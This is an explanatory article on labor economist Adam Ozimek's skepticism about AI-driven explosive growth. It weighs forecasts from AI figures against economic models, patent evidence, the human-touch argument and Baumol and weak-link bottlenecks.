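# Adam Ozimek's doubts about AI-driven explosive economic growth

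## Who Ozimek is and which forecasts are in dispute

Adam Ozimek is a labor economist and the chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington, D.C. In February 2026 he described how he expects artificial intelligence (AI) to affect the economy in two essays and an interview. Roughly, he thinks that very capable AI may well arrive but that very fast economic growth need not follow. Several people in the AI industry disagree, and speak of output growing by 10, 15 or even 30 percent a year, compared with the long-run US rate of about 2 percent. Ozimek does not discuss those figures and gives no growth forecast of his own. He offers reasons why the economy might struggle to put abundant machine intelligence to use, and those reasons bear on the high forecasts whether or not he had them in mind.

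Ozimek joined the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) on 14 March 2022 as its first chief economist, according to EIG's *Q&A with EIG Chief Economist Adam Ozimek*. By his own account, he had earlier been chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and a senior economist at Moody's Analytics, where he managed forecasts of US demographics. EIG's *Dr. Adam Ozimek Joins EIG as Chief Economist* lists demographics, remote work and immigration among his fields, but not AI. He also part-owns a combined restaurant, bar, arcade and bowling alley, as his colleague Cardiff Garcia mentions in EIG's podcast interview *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), and much of his thinking about automation starts from waiters and bartenders. When he joined EIG, he was already worried about a long decline in economic dynamism, the rate at which firms start, grow, shrink and close, and at which workers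 and capital move between them. Much of his later argument about AI and growth draws on that worry.

### What the growth rates mean

Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in an economy's output of goods and services, adjusted for price changes. Output can rise because people work more hours in total or because they produce more per hour. The rise in output per hour is called productivity growth. When the workforce hardly grows, nearly all GDP growth has to come from productivity, so arguments about AI and GDP often become arguments about productivity.

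Explosive growth means growth about ten times the recent rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, much as the Industrial Revolution did. These definitions nearly coincide because world output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year. US output per person has grown by closer to 2 percent a year, so people in the debate use "explosive growth" for both 20 and 30 percent.

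At a yearly growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is about 35 years at 2 percent, 3.8 years at 20 percent, and 2.6 years at 30 percent. After 18 years of 30 percent growth, an economy would be more than a hundred times its original size. No country has grown nearly that fast for long. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* notes that this includes poor countries that were rapidly catching up with rich ones. The economist Matt Clancy, debating Tamay Besiroglu in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, said that ten years of 20 percent growth would bring about 90 years of progress at the twentieth century's pace. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

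Ben Moll and Alex Imas, two economists who doubt the high forecasts, suggest in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that readers first ask how much richer they expect to be in 15 years and only then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes just 4.7 percent growth a year. Annual growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The exercise makes growth percentages easier to grasp, but it is not evidence against high growth, since intuitions about what is "a lot" come from a slow-growing past. Moll and Imas concede this and stress that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits.

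### The forecasts

The highest growth forecasts come from people who build AI or used to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas trace the figure to his February 2026 New York Times interview, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, in which he also said of the disruption to jobs, "This is happening over low single digit numbers of years." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

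Amodei and Aschenbrenner both describe what AI *could* do, which is a weaker claim than a central forecast. Anthropic's own economic model is more conservative than the claims of Amodei, its chief executive. Moll and Imas note that growth reaches double digits only in the scenario the company labels "extreme" and stays well within single digits in the two milder ones. Moll and Imas regard growth of 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money against the highest forecasts.

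Economists who build models disagree almost as widely. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected their estimates in a table, and the lowest is from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. In April 2024, Acemoglu assumed that 20 percent of US tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He estimated that AI would save about 27 percent of the labor cost of each of these tasks. Since labor is only part of total cost, total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labor and capital) would rise by no more than 0.71 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year. In March 2023, Goldman Sachs had expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

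Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, writing a month before Acemoglu, ranked tasks by how much computation each one takes and assumed that AI would automate progressively more demanding ones. If AI can do all of them within 20 years, growth in their simulations rises to about 18 percent a year, because machines, which firms can always build more of, have then replaced scarce labor everywhere. GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in March 2025, produces even faster growth. Under its default settings, world output grows by 30 percent a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, its lead author, wrote of the next ten years, "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth in the US". Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that when the modelers allowed for investors' uncertainty and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs, among other things, growth was 12 percent at the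 point where AI had automated 40 percent of tasks. Growth still became explosive near full automation.

These numbers are harder to compare than a single table suggests. Acemoglu estimated what AI would add over one decade if it took over a small share of work. Korinek and Suh calculated total growth if AI took over all of it. A reader could accept both calculations and still have to decide how much work AI will take over. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap to three disputes: whether AI will master work such as nursing and teaching, where it is hard to tell whether a job was done well; whether regulation, liability and inertia will stop firms from using what AI can do; and whether AI can take over research itself.

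Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger and a large team surveyed economists and others about the US economy for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The respondents included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters known as "superforecasters", and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but forecast annual GDP growth of 2.5 percent. This modest figure is still above official and private baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

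The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* described three possible scenarios for 2030 and asked economists how likely each was. They gave 47 percent to moderate progress, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, and 14 percent to rapid progress, in which it outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks. That leaves about 39 percent for slow progress. If rapid progress does occur, the economists expected economic growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, according to the research team's summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*. They also expected about 10 million fewer jobs in that scenario, and a rise to 80 percent in the share of wealth held by the richest tenth.

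Most of the disagreement in the survey was among people who imagined the same AI and drew different economic conclusions from it. Only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts lay between the scenarios, which differed in how capable AI becomes. This is evidence against the idea that economists give low numbers because they underrate the technology. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, cites a finding from the institute's work that reflects a similar attitude. About 80 percent of each group thought that the world at the end of 2030 would look a lot like that of 2026.

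The survey's median does not show the minority who expect something drastic, and nobody has a track record at forecasting 2050. The respondents also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026. In September of that year, Moll and Imas wrote that the explosion in capabilities was already happening, so the 14 percent chance that economists gave to rapid progress now looks low. Giving that scenario more weight moves the expected growth rate from 2.5 percent towards 3.5 percent, which is still far below 10 percent.

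| Annual growth | Output doubles in | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Who gives the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 | Median in every survey group |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 | Survey, if AI advances rapidly |
| 4–5% | 14–18 years | 1.5–1.6 | Moll and Imas, as a baseline |
| 10–15% | 5–7 years | 2.6–4.0 | Amodei |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 5.2 | Korinek and Suh, with full automation |
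| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Aschenbrenner; Epoch AI's default model |

### Where Ozimek stands

Ozimek is closer to the optimists about AI technology than his doubts about growth might suggest. Dario Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center" and thinks it is only a few years off, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag, his colleague at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), took up the phrase in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published on 13 February 2026. They wrote that it sounds like science fiction, "and yet it becomes more plausible by the day". But they argued that a sudden supply of machine researchers and their ideas "might not automatically translate into a productivity boom", because other things hold back firms' growth. They allow that AI's ideas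 may raise growth, and that AI may also raise it by making some goods and services cheaper to provide.

Four days earlier, in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Ozimek had criticized a different group, commentators who call AI both a useless bubble and a destroyer of all jobs. He wished these "economic doomers" would at least be consistent. He is optimistic because he thinks customers will keep wanting people to do certain work, but he added that nothing he had said was "evidence that AI won't drive rapid and disruptive change". In the interview with Garcia, he said it is hard to rule out a world in which automation disrupts the labor market, though "it's not my base case", and he gave no probability for that outcome.

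Ozimek told Garcia that if AI displaced enough white-collar workers to cause widespread unemployment, productivity and GDP would have to be growing rapidly too, and the government could afford large remedies. This is open to question, since a machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces can put that worker out of a job while adding little to output. Even if he is right, rapid growth might come without mass unemployment, so his calm about jobs is not in itself a forecast of slow growth.

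Asked about the harm that AI might do, Ozimek called a six-month pause in AI research "a fool's errand" that rests on the mistaken idea that people can control a big technological wave. He argued that books, cars and the internet all did damage that no one could have prevented by planning, and that planning brings diminishing returns. Garcia agreed that a pause was wrong but thought that people should still try to prevent misuse in advance. Ozimek replied that accepting misuse as inevitable is a way of facing it. He didn't name anyone who supported a pause, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, asked for a six-month pause in an open letter in March 2023. Ozimek's examples all involve people using a tool badly, so they do little to answer another danger raised in the letter, that humans could lose control of the AI systems themselves.

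Ozimek appears to have had no direct public exchange with Amodei, Aschenbrenner or any other forecaster of very fast growth. The clearest documented engagement is his essay with Goldschlag. It came out the day after Amodei's New York Times interview, but Goldschlag and Ozimek respond to the "country of geniuses" idea and don't address the 10 to 15 percent figure.

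## Why more ideas may not bring much faster growth

Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses" would consist of millions of AI agents, each able to complete a project on its own like a capable employee. In their essay, Goldschlag and Ozimek ask what growth theory implies for an economy where such agents produce a great many new ideas. They doubt the usual answer, that more researchers bring more growth, because the United States has already added a great many researchers and growth has not picked up.

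### Romer's equation and the missing growth

The usual answer goes back to a model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990 and that later won him a Nobel Prize. In this model any number of firms can use the same idea at once, whereas only one crew can use a given bulldozer. New ideas therefore raise what the same workers can produce, and in the long run output grows as fast as the stock of ideas:

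*g* = *δ* × *H*

Here *g* is the growth rate, *H* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how much growth each researcher contributes. Doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate.

Inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. If the number of researchers (*H*) quadruples and growth (*g*) stays the same, the growth per researcher (*δ*) must fall to a quarter. At 2 percent growth, for example, each researcher accounts for 0.02 of a percentage point if there are 100 of them, but only 0.005 if there are 400.

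Goldschlag and Ozimek cite the economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who think efficiency really did fall, because ideas are getting harder to find. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. They found that keeping up this pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. They measured research as total spending divided by the average cost of a skilled worker, so their count of "researchers" also reflects spending on equipment. They found similar declines in efficiency in various industries.

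This sounds like bad news for AI-driven growth, but Goldschlag and Ozimek read it the other way. If growth is weak only because each researcher achieves less, the cure is more and better researchers, and a country of geniuses would supply them. There is a catch, which shows up in a version of the model that Jones proposed in 1995:

*g* = *δ* × *H* / *A*ᵝ

*A* is the stock of ideas already found, and a positive *β* means that each addition to the stock makes further growth harder. Since *A* keeps rising, a fixed number of researchers, however large, brings slower and slower growth. Steady growth needs a research workforce that keeps growing, and for growth to be ten times as fast, the workforce must grow ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the required rate at 40 percent a year. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long, but the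 number of AI systems might. Erdil and Besiroglu used estimates from Bloom and his coauthors and still got explosive growth in their model, provided that AI can substitute for human labor in general.

### Evidence from firms' patents

Bloom and his coauthors inferred research efficiency from growth, which works only if ideas turn into growth at a constant rate and nothing else interferes. If weaker competition had slowed growth, for example, they would have mistaken the slowdown for a fall in research efficiency. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore examined separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. They matched Census Bureau records of private nonfarm US employers from 1977 to 2021 with those firms' patents. Goldschlag worked on both this study and the essay, so the essay is not independent support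 for the study.

Firms' real spending on research and development (R&D) nearly tripled over the period, and patents per real R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time and found that 10 percent more R&D spending went with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6 percent more by the 2010s. But for companies listed on the stock market, which much of the earlier research relied on, patents per R&D dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start.

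Ideas also continued to raise growth. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents over five years went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in its sales per worker in 1977–82 and an extra 3.7 points in 2012–17. These are correlations, and patents capture only some of a firm's ideas, but they don't suggest that ideas have lost their value to the firms that own them.

From the 1990s on, the part of growth that all patenting firms had in common, whatever their patents, weakened. Goldschlag and Ozimek treat this common trend as central to explaining why so much extra research has not produced a boom. They wrote their essay before the 2026 figures appeared, and the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* reported "strong evidence of secular decreases in output unrelated to patenting". The 2026 figures fit their essay less well. For sales per worker,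 the common part of growth rose until the early 1990s and then fell to about its 1977–82 level. That fall can help explain the slowdown since the 1990s, but because the common part ended about where it began, it cannot explain why growth was no faster after four decades in which research tripled.

Fort and colleagues also broke down the total sales growth of patenting firms. The table gives their results in percentage points for each five-year period. "Other factors" are the common trend and the effects of firms' size and age.

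| Period | Total sales growth | Predicted from patents | Predicted from employment | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every period, with no upward trend, so a drag was not canceling out a growing contribution from ideas. Fort and colleagues' main explanation is that more R&D raises the number of new patents but not necessarily the rate at which the stock of patents grows. A firm that adds 10 patents to a stock of 100 increases it by 10 percent, and so does a firm that adds 20 to a stock of 200.

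Fort and colleagues are closer to Bloom's group than their title suggests. In Jones's equation, if *β* is between 0 and 1, each researcher finds more ideas a year as the stock of ideas grows, but adds less to the stock's percentage growth. Patents per dollar can then rise while growth per researcher falls. However, Fort and colleagues point out that the national stock of patents has grown at an increasing rate, which is hard to reconcile with a steady exhaustion of ideas.

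### Would far more ideas still raise growth?

Suppose that Goldschlag and Ozimek are right about the past, and a common drag did hide the benefits of extra research. It does not follow that the drag would hide the benefits of vastly more. If ideas still raise firms' growth as much as they used to, a flood of them should raise it further unless the drag grows too. An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Let

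growth = 0.5 × ideas + trend

with growth in percent a year and "ideas" as an index of how many new ones appear. With 4 ideas and a trend of 0, the economy grows by 2 percent. With 8 ideas and a trend of −2, it again grows by 2 percent, so the growth rate conceals a doubling of ideas. If AI then raises the number to 80 and the trend stays at −2, growth is 38 percent. Holding growth at 2 percent would take a trend of −38. These numbers are an illustration and nobody's estimate, but the essay contains no argument that the drag would grow like this.

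The calculation overstates growth if firms gain at one another's expense. A firm with a new patent may grow by taking customers from its rivals, and if every firm has ten times as many ideas, such gains cancel out. Fort and colleagues compared firms with different patent growth in the same period, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the innovators' extra growth was new output. If 0.4 of the 0.5 percentage points of firm growth per idea came from rivals, each idea would add only 0.1 points to the growth of the whole economy. Two percent growth with 8 ideas would then imply a trend of +1.2 percent, and 80 ideas would bring growth of 9.2 percent. But other firms may learn from an innovator's ideas, in which case the innovator's own growth understates what the economy gains.

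The example also assumes that growth depends on the number of new ideas, whereas the growth of firms in the study depended on how fast their stock of patents grew. A single jump in the number of new ideas would raise growth at first, but the effect would fade as the stock caught up. Patents also increase less than proportionally with research. The study's latest estimate implies that ten times the R&D would go with about three times the patents, though it is based on ordinary changes in firms' budgets and is a poor guide to a tenfold increase.

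These corrections could greatly reduce the 38 percent figure. It would fall all the way back to 2 percent only if rivals lost everything that innovators gained, or if the drag grew along with the number of ideas. The first is hard to believe, given how much of today's prosperity rests on past inventions. The second is more plausible, though how plausible depends on what the drag is.

### Three candidate drags

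Fort and colleagues do not identify the cause of the common trend. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest three possible causes, all connected with the decline in economic dynamism that worried Ozimek before he wrote about AI. According to *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), dynamism has declined since the early 1980s, as markets have become more concentrated and people have started fewer businesses.

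Their list begins with slower diffusion of ideas. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates showed that several changes that have happened, including higher markups of prices over costs and fewer new firms, are what we would expect if ideas spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest. Fort and colleagues also suspect that firms now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because the owners of ideas have found it easier to shut rivals out. This drag could well grow with the supply of ideas, since leading firms would make more discoveries that others fail to copy.

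Goldschlag and Ozimek write that firms on the frontier "appear to be doing fine" while laggards fall behind, but there is some evidence against this. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, separated leading firms from followers in manufacturing, where labor productivity growth fell from about 3.5 percent a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–22. They found that the slowdown was broad-based, so slow copying by laggards cannot fully explain it.

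A reader who commented on the essay in the Economic Innovation Group's newsletter thought that AI completely changes how ideas spread. AI systems can share weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and so pass on a whole body of knowledge in seconds, an advantage over human experts, who take years to train. But firms also use secrecy and patents to keep ideas from spreading, and a company whose AI had made a valuable discovery would have good reason to guard it. The commenter's objection is stronger for general know-how that an AI developer sells to everyone. Fort and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude models, which raise productivity in many firms and industries, as a technology whose benefits may spread this way, though they add that changes in market structure could hinder this. Firms must also adopt such a model before they gain from it.

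The next candidate is demographic change. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin found that slower growth in the labor supply since the 1970s was an important cause of the long decline in the startup rate. When the workforce grows more slowly, there is room for fewer new employers. It isn't obvious why more ideas from AI would worsen this drag, and AI that does people's work might relieve it.

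The last possible explanation is regulation and rent-seeking. Rent-seeking means using political influence to obtain profits that a firm could not earn in open competition, for instance by lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out. Goldschlag and Ozimek cite work by Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti, who found that market leaders are much more likely than other firms to have political connections and much less likely to innovate. They also report that Goldschlag and the economist Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in dynamism, which weakens their case. State and local rules, and rent-seeking through other means, remain possible explanations. A surge in inventions would threaten more incumbents and might provoke more of this resistance, so this drag on growth could also increase.

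Erdil and Besiroglu accept that limits on developing and deploying AI could prevent a tenfold acceleration in growth. But such limits would generally need lasting global coordination, which they think may be infeasible when the rewards for ignoring the limits are so large and AI training keeps getting cheaper. Their argument is about world output, which one large permissive country might be enough to transform. It is less convincing for the United States alone, where hospitals or builders could persuade legislators to keep new methods out without any help from abroad.

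### Hypotheses waiting for a test

The essay's three drags slow an idea down after someone has found it. Researchers who already use AI describe an earlier delay, when they have a promising hypothesis but no quick way to test it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. (Alex Imas, one of the study's leaders, is the economist who with Ben Moll doubts the highest growth forecasts.) The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

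But 41 percent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44 percent said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists have to make a protein and try it in a living system to test a prediction about it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

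The survey is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it may seem. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog is also compatible with faster discovery, because a laboratory that tests twice as many hypotheses as before still falls behind if AI proposes four times as many. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji 2026), an OpenAI study of academics enrolled in one of the company's ChatGPT plans, 98 percent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

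A better reason to expect a limit comes from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), who studied US patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They concluded that researchers had become about 1 percent more productive each year and that the scarce input was R&D capital, the equipment and facilities that research requires. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and this capital at 0.7 to 0.8. An elasticity below 1 means that neither can fully make up for a lack of the other. As a rough illustration, suppose the elasticity is 0.75, researchers and capital have equal weight, and capital is fixed. Ten times as many researchers would then produce about 2.5 times as many ideas, and even an unlimited number would produce only eight times as many.

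*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that extra AI thinking becomes less and less useful when equipment is scarce, but argues that the need for experiments and capital is unlikely to prevent a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. That would be more than ten times the normal pace, a little above the ceiling in the illustration, so society would also have to build laboratories much faster. The 0.75 estimate comes from a period when human researchers did nearly all the thinking. AI might design experiments that need less equipment, or replace some of them with simulations, which would make that estimate too pessimistic.

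Goldschlag and Ozimek leave room for such possibilities, and suggest that AI could help researchers and policymakers study the drags and reduce them. They also concede that AI may raise growth by making some goods and services cheaper to provide. This concession is important because lower costs do not require a scientific discovery or its spread from firm to firm. A company that can answer its customers' calls at a tenth of the former cost benefits immediately. The growth that can come from such savings depends on how many of the things people buy can be provided by a machine, and on whether people will accept them from one.

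## Work that people want done by people

Ozimek thinks people will often choose human workers over machines because they already do. In his Economic Innovation Group essay on the human touch, he collects jobs that machines could have taken over long ago but that people still do because customers value having a person do them. The essay is about whether there will be work, and Ozimek draws no conclusion from it about growth rates. But a preference for human work can also limit growth, since firms can't produce more workers, such as waiters, the way they can build more machines.

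### Pianists and waiters

Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. It read the notes from holes in a roll of paper, and a person only had to pump the pedals. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, while the player piano has almost disappeared. Recordings competed with musicians more successfully. When films gained sound in the late 1920s, musicians campaigned against "canned music", and cinemas did stop employing them. Yet more than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since at least 1850.

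Restaurants are Ozimek's other main case. In 2013, the Chili's chain put tablets on the tables of 125 restaurants so that customers could order and pay without a waiter. Thousands of restaurants now have them, but there are still 1.9 million waiters, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to fall by only 1 percent over the next decade. Ozimek says the job has been fully automated "on paper", which is an exaggeration, since a tablet can't carry plates or clear a table. The 3.2 million cashiers he cites are also doubtful evidence, because shops may keep them to prevent theft or to help customers who have trouble with self-checkout.

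Musicians are also a weaker example than they look. A commenter on the essay pointed out that, going by Ozimek's own chart, the number of musicians has grown about 2.5 times since 1900, while the population has grown more than 4.5 times. On those figures, there are about 45 percent fewer musicians per person. The 2.5 is the commenter's estimate from the chart, but the decline would disappear only if the number of musicians in 1900 was little more than half what the commenter took it to be.

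Ozimek conjectures that the human touch is a "normal good", meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. He admits that evidence is hard to find, but points out that people eat out more than ever and that luxury shops employ highly trained sales staff. At 2 percent growth a year, Americans have become about twelve times as rich since 1900, yet they employ fewer musicians per head than they did then. This suggests that a cheap substitute can outweigh a very large rise in income. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because recordings became almost free while the cost of hiring a pianist rose along with other wages.

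A normal good can also take a shrinking share of income. If someone's income doubles and they spend 50 percent more on concerts, concerts are a normal good, but the share of income spent on them falls by a quarter. Greater wealth alone makes human work a larger part of the economy only if spending on that work rises faster than income.

Ozimek concedes that the human touch is irrelevant in plenty of jobs, and that customers may give it up if the machine is good or cheap enough. Craft fairs still sell handmade furniture, but factories make nearly all the furniture people buy. In his Economic Innovation Group interview, he also divides jobs into tasks. Machines in a nursing home might lift residents out of their chairs and watch for problems, leaving staff more time to talk to them. The human touch therefore protects a smaller part of the economy than the number of waiters, nurses and teachers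 would suggest.

### The Baumol effect

The main link between such work and growth appears only in a footnote to Ozimek's essay, where he credits one of his examples, violinists playing Schubert, to a 1965 paper on the performing arts by the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. A Schubert quartet still takes four players and the same number of minutes as in the 1820s, but factory workers now produce many times more per hour, and their wages have risen accordingly. Orchestras have to offer comparable wages or lose their players, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. If people keep attending, concerts take a larger share of spending. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth become more expensive and tend to take a larger share of spending as other sectors improve.

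The effect slows growth because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, each weighted by its share of spending. Take an invented economy in which machines run one sector, whose output grows by 50 percent a year, and people do the work in the other, whose output grows by 1 percent. If the machine sector accounts for 30 percent of spending, total growth is

0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 1% = 15.7%

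As machine-made goods become cheaper, suppose that their share of spending falls to 10 percent. Growth is then

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 1% = 5.9%

Neither sector has slowed down, yet the economy grows little more than a third as fast.

How quickly the machine sector's share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, the share would drop from 30 to 10 percent in about three and a half years. At 1, the share would never change, and growth would stay at 15.7 percent. Above 1, buyers would switch to machine-made goods enough that the share would rise and growth would speed up.

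An industry's share of the economy can shrink even as its output grows. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives the standard example of farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, although farms produce far more food. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a similar point about computers, which are everywhere but earn only a few percent of GDP because their prices have fallen so fast.

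### Weak links

Charles Jones, who proposed the 1995 growth equation, has worked out with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti what the same logic implies for AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the whole. A single brittle rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however good the other parts were. Suppose that AI did some set of tasks infinitely well, that these tasks now account for a share *s* of all costs, and that nothing else changed. GDP would then be multiplied by

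(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with *σ* at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work and that this work is worth a third of GDP. With their preferred *σ* of 0.3, GDP rises by about 19 percent (they print 18). But with *σ* at 0.75 it more than triples, so the answer depends heavily on a number that economists know only roughly.

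These are one-off gains. To study growth, Jones and Tonetti model automation that spreads from task to task and speeds up research. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. In Jones's newer simulations, presented in May 2026, it reaches 13 percent by 2040, which is within Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent. So even economists who stress bottlenecks can get growth in that range, but only by assuming a sharp break with the past.

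Long-run growth depends on whether any tasks stay with people for good. If 5 percent of them do, perfect automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6 at a *σ* of 0.3. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If no tasks stay with people, output explodes before 2060 in the faster simulation.

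The historical half of their work is fragile because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call "heroic". They calculate from its answers that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kinds of task. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

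Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes an earlier version of the model for having nothing specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task by the same percentage. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. He also objects that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose number grows with investment. Adding digital workers would change less than he suggests, since Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely within a task. His point about inventors is stronger, because a bottleneck that attracts most of the world's inventors may not last long. He admits that he has not built a model to show how much difference this would make.

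Inventors can't do much, however, about a bottleneck that exists because customers want a person to do the work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sports. A good enough robot could do the wiring and play tennis, but people might not pay to watch it play. Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, accepts in a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), that people may remain in sports or dementia care, but denies that growth depends on such tasks. Whether it does depends on how much of their money people will want to spend on work done by other people.

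### How much a taste for people could slow growth

Imas develops Ozimek's idea into a forecast that a great deal of spending will move to a "relational sector" of services such as nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and live performance, in which the person is part of what the customer buys. He relies on the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. This is better evidence than Ozimek offers, because it concerns spending that rises faster than the total budget.

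Imas also cites an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. When there was one copy instead of many, bids rose by 44 percent for human-made prints but only 21 percent for AI-generated ones. The result suggests that buyers see AI art as easy to reproduce, though an experiment on art prints is weak evidence about work such as nursing.

In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell objected that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending even though people are now hundreds of times richer. He argued that this is because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy. Comparing rich and poor households today shows what people do with more money when the choice of goods stays the same, but AI would bring new goods as well as more money. The decline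 in musicians per head fits Trammell's account better than Imas's.

Imas calls the Baumol effect "a feature, not a bug", because people will find work in the sectors that resist automation. The effect still slows growth, because as more spending moves to sectors like nursing and music, the economy's growth rate gets closer to the rate in those sectors.

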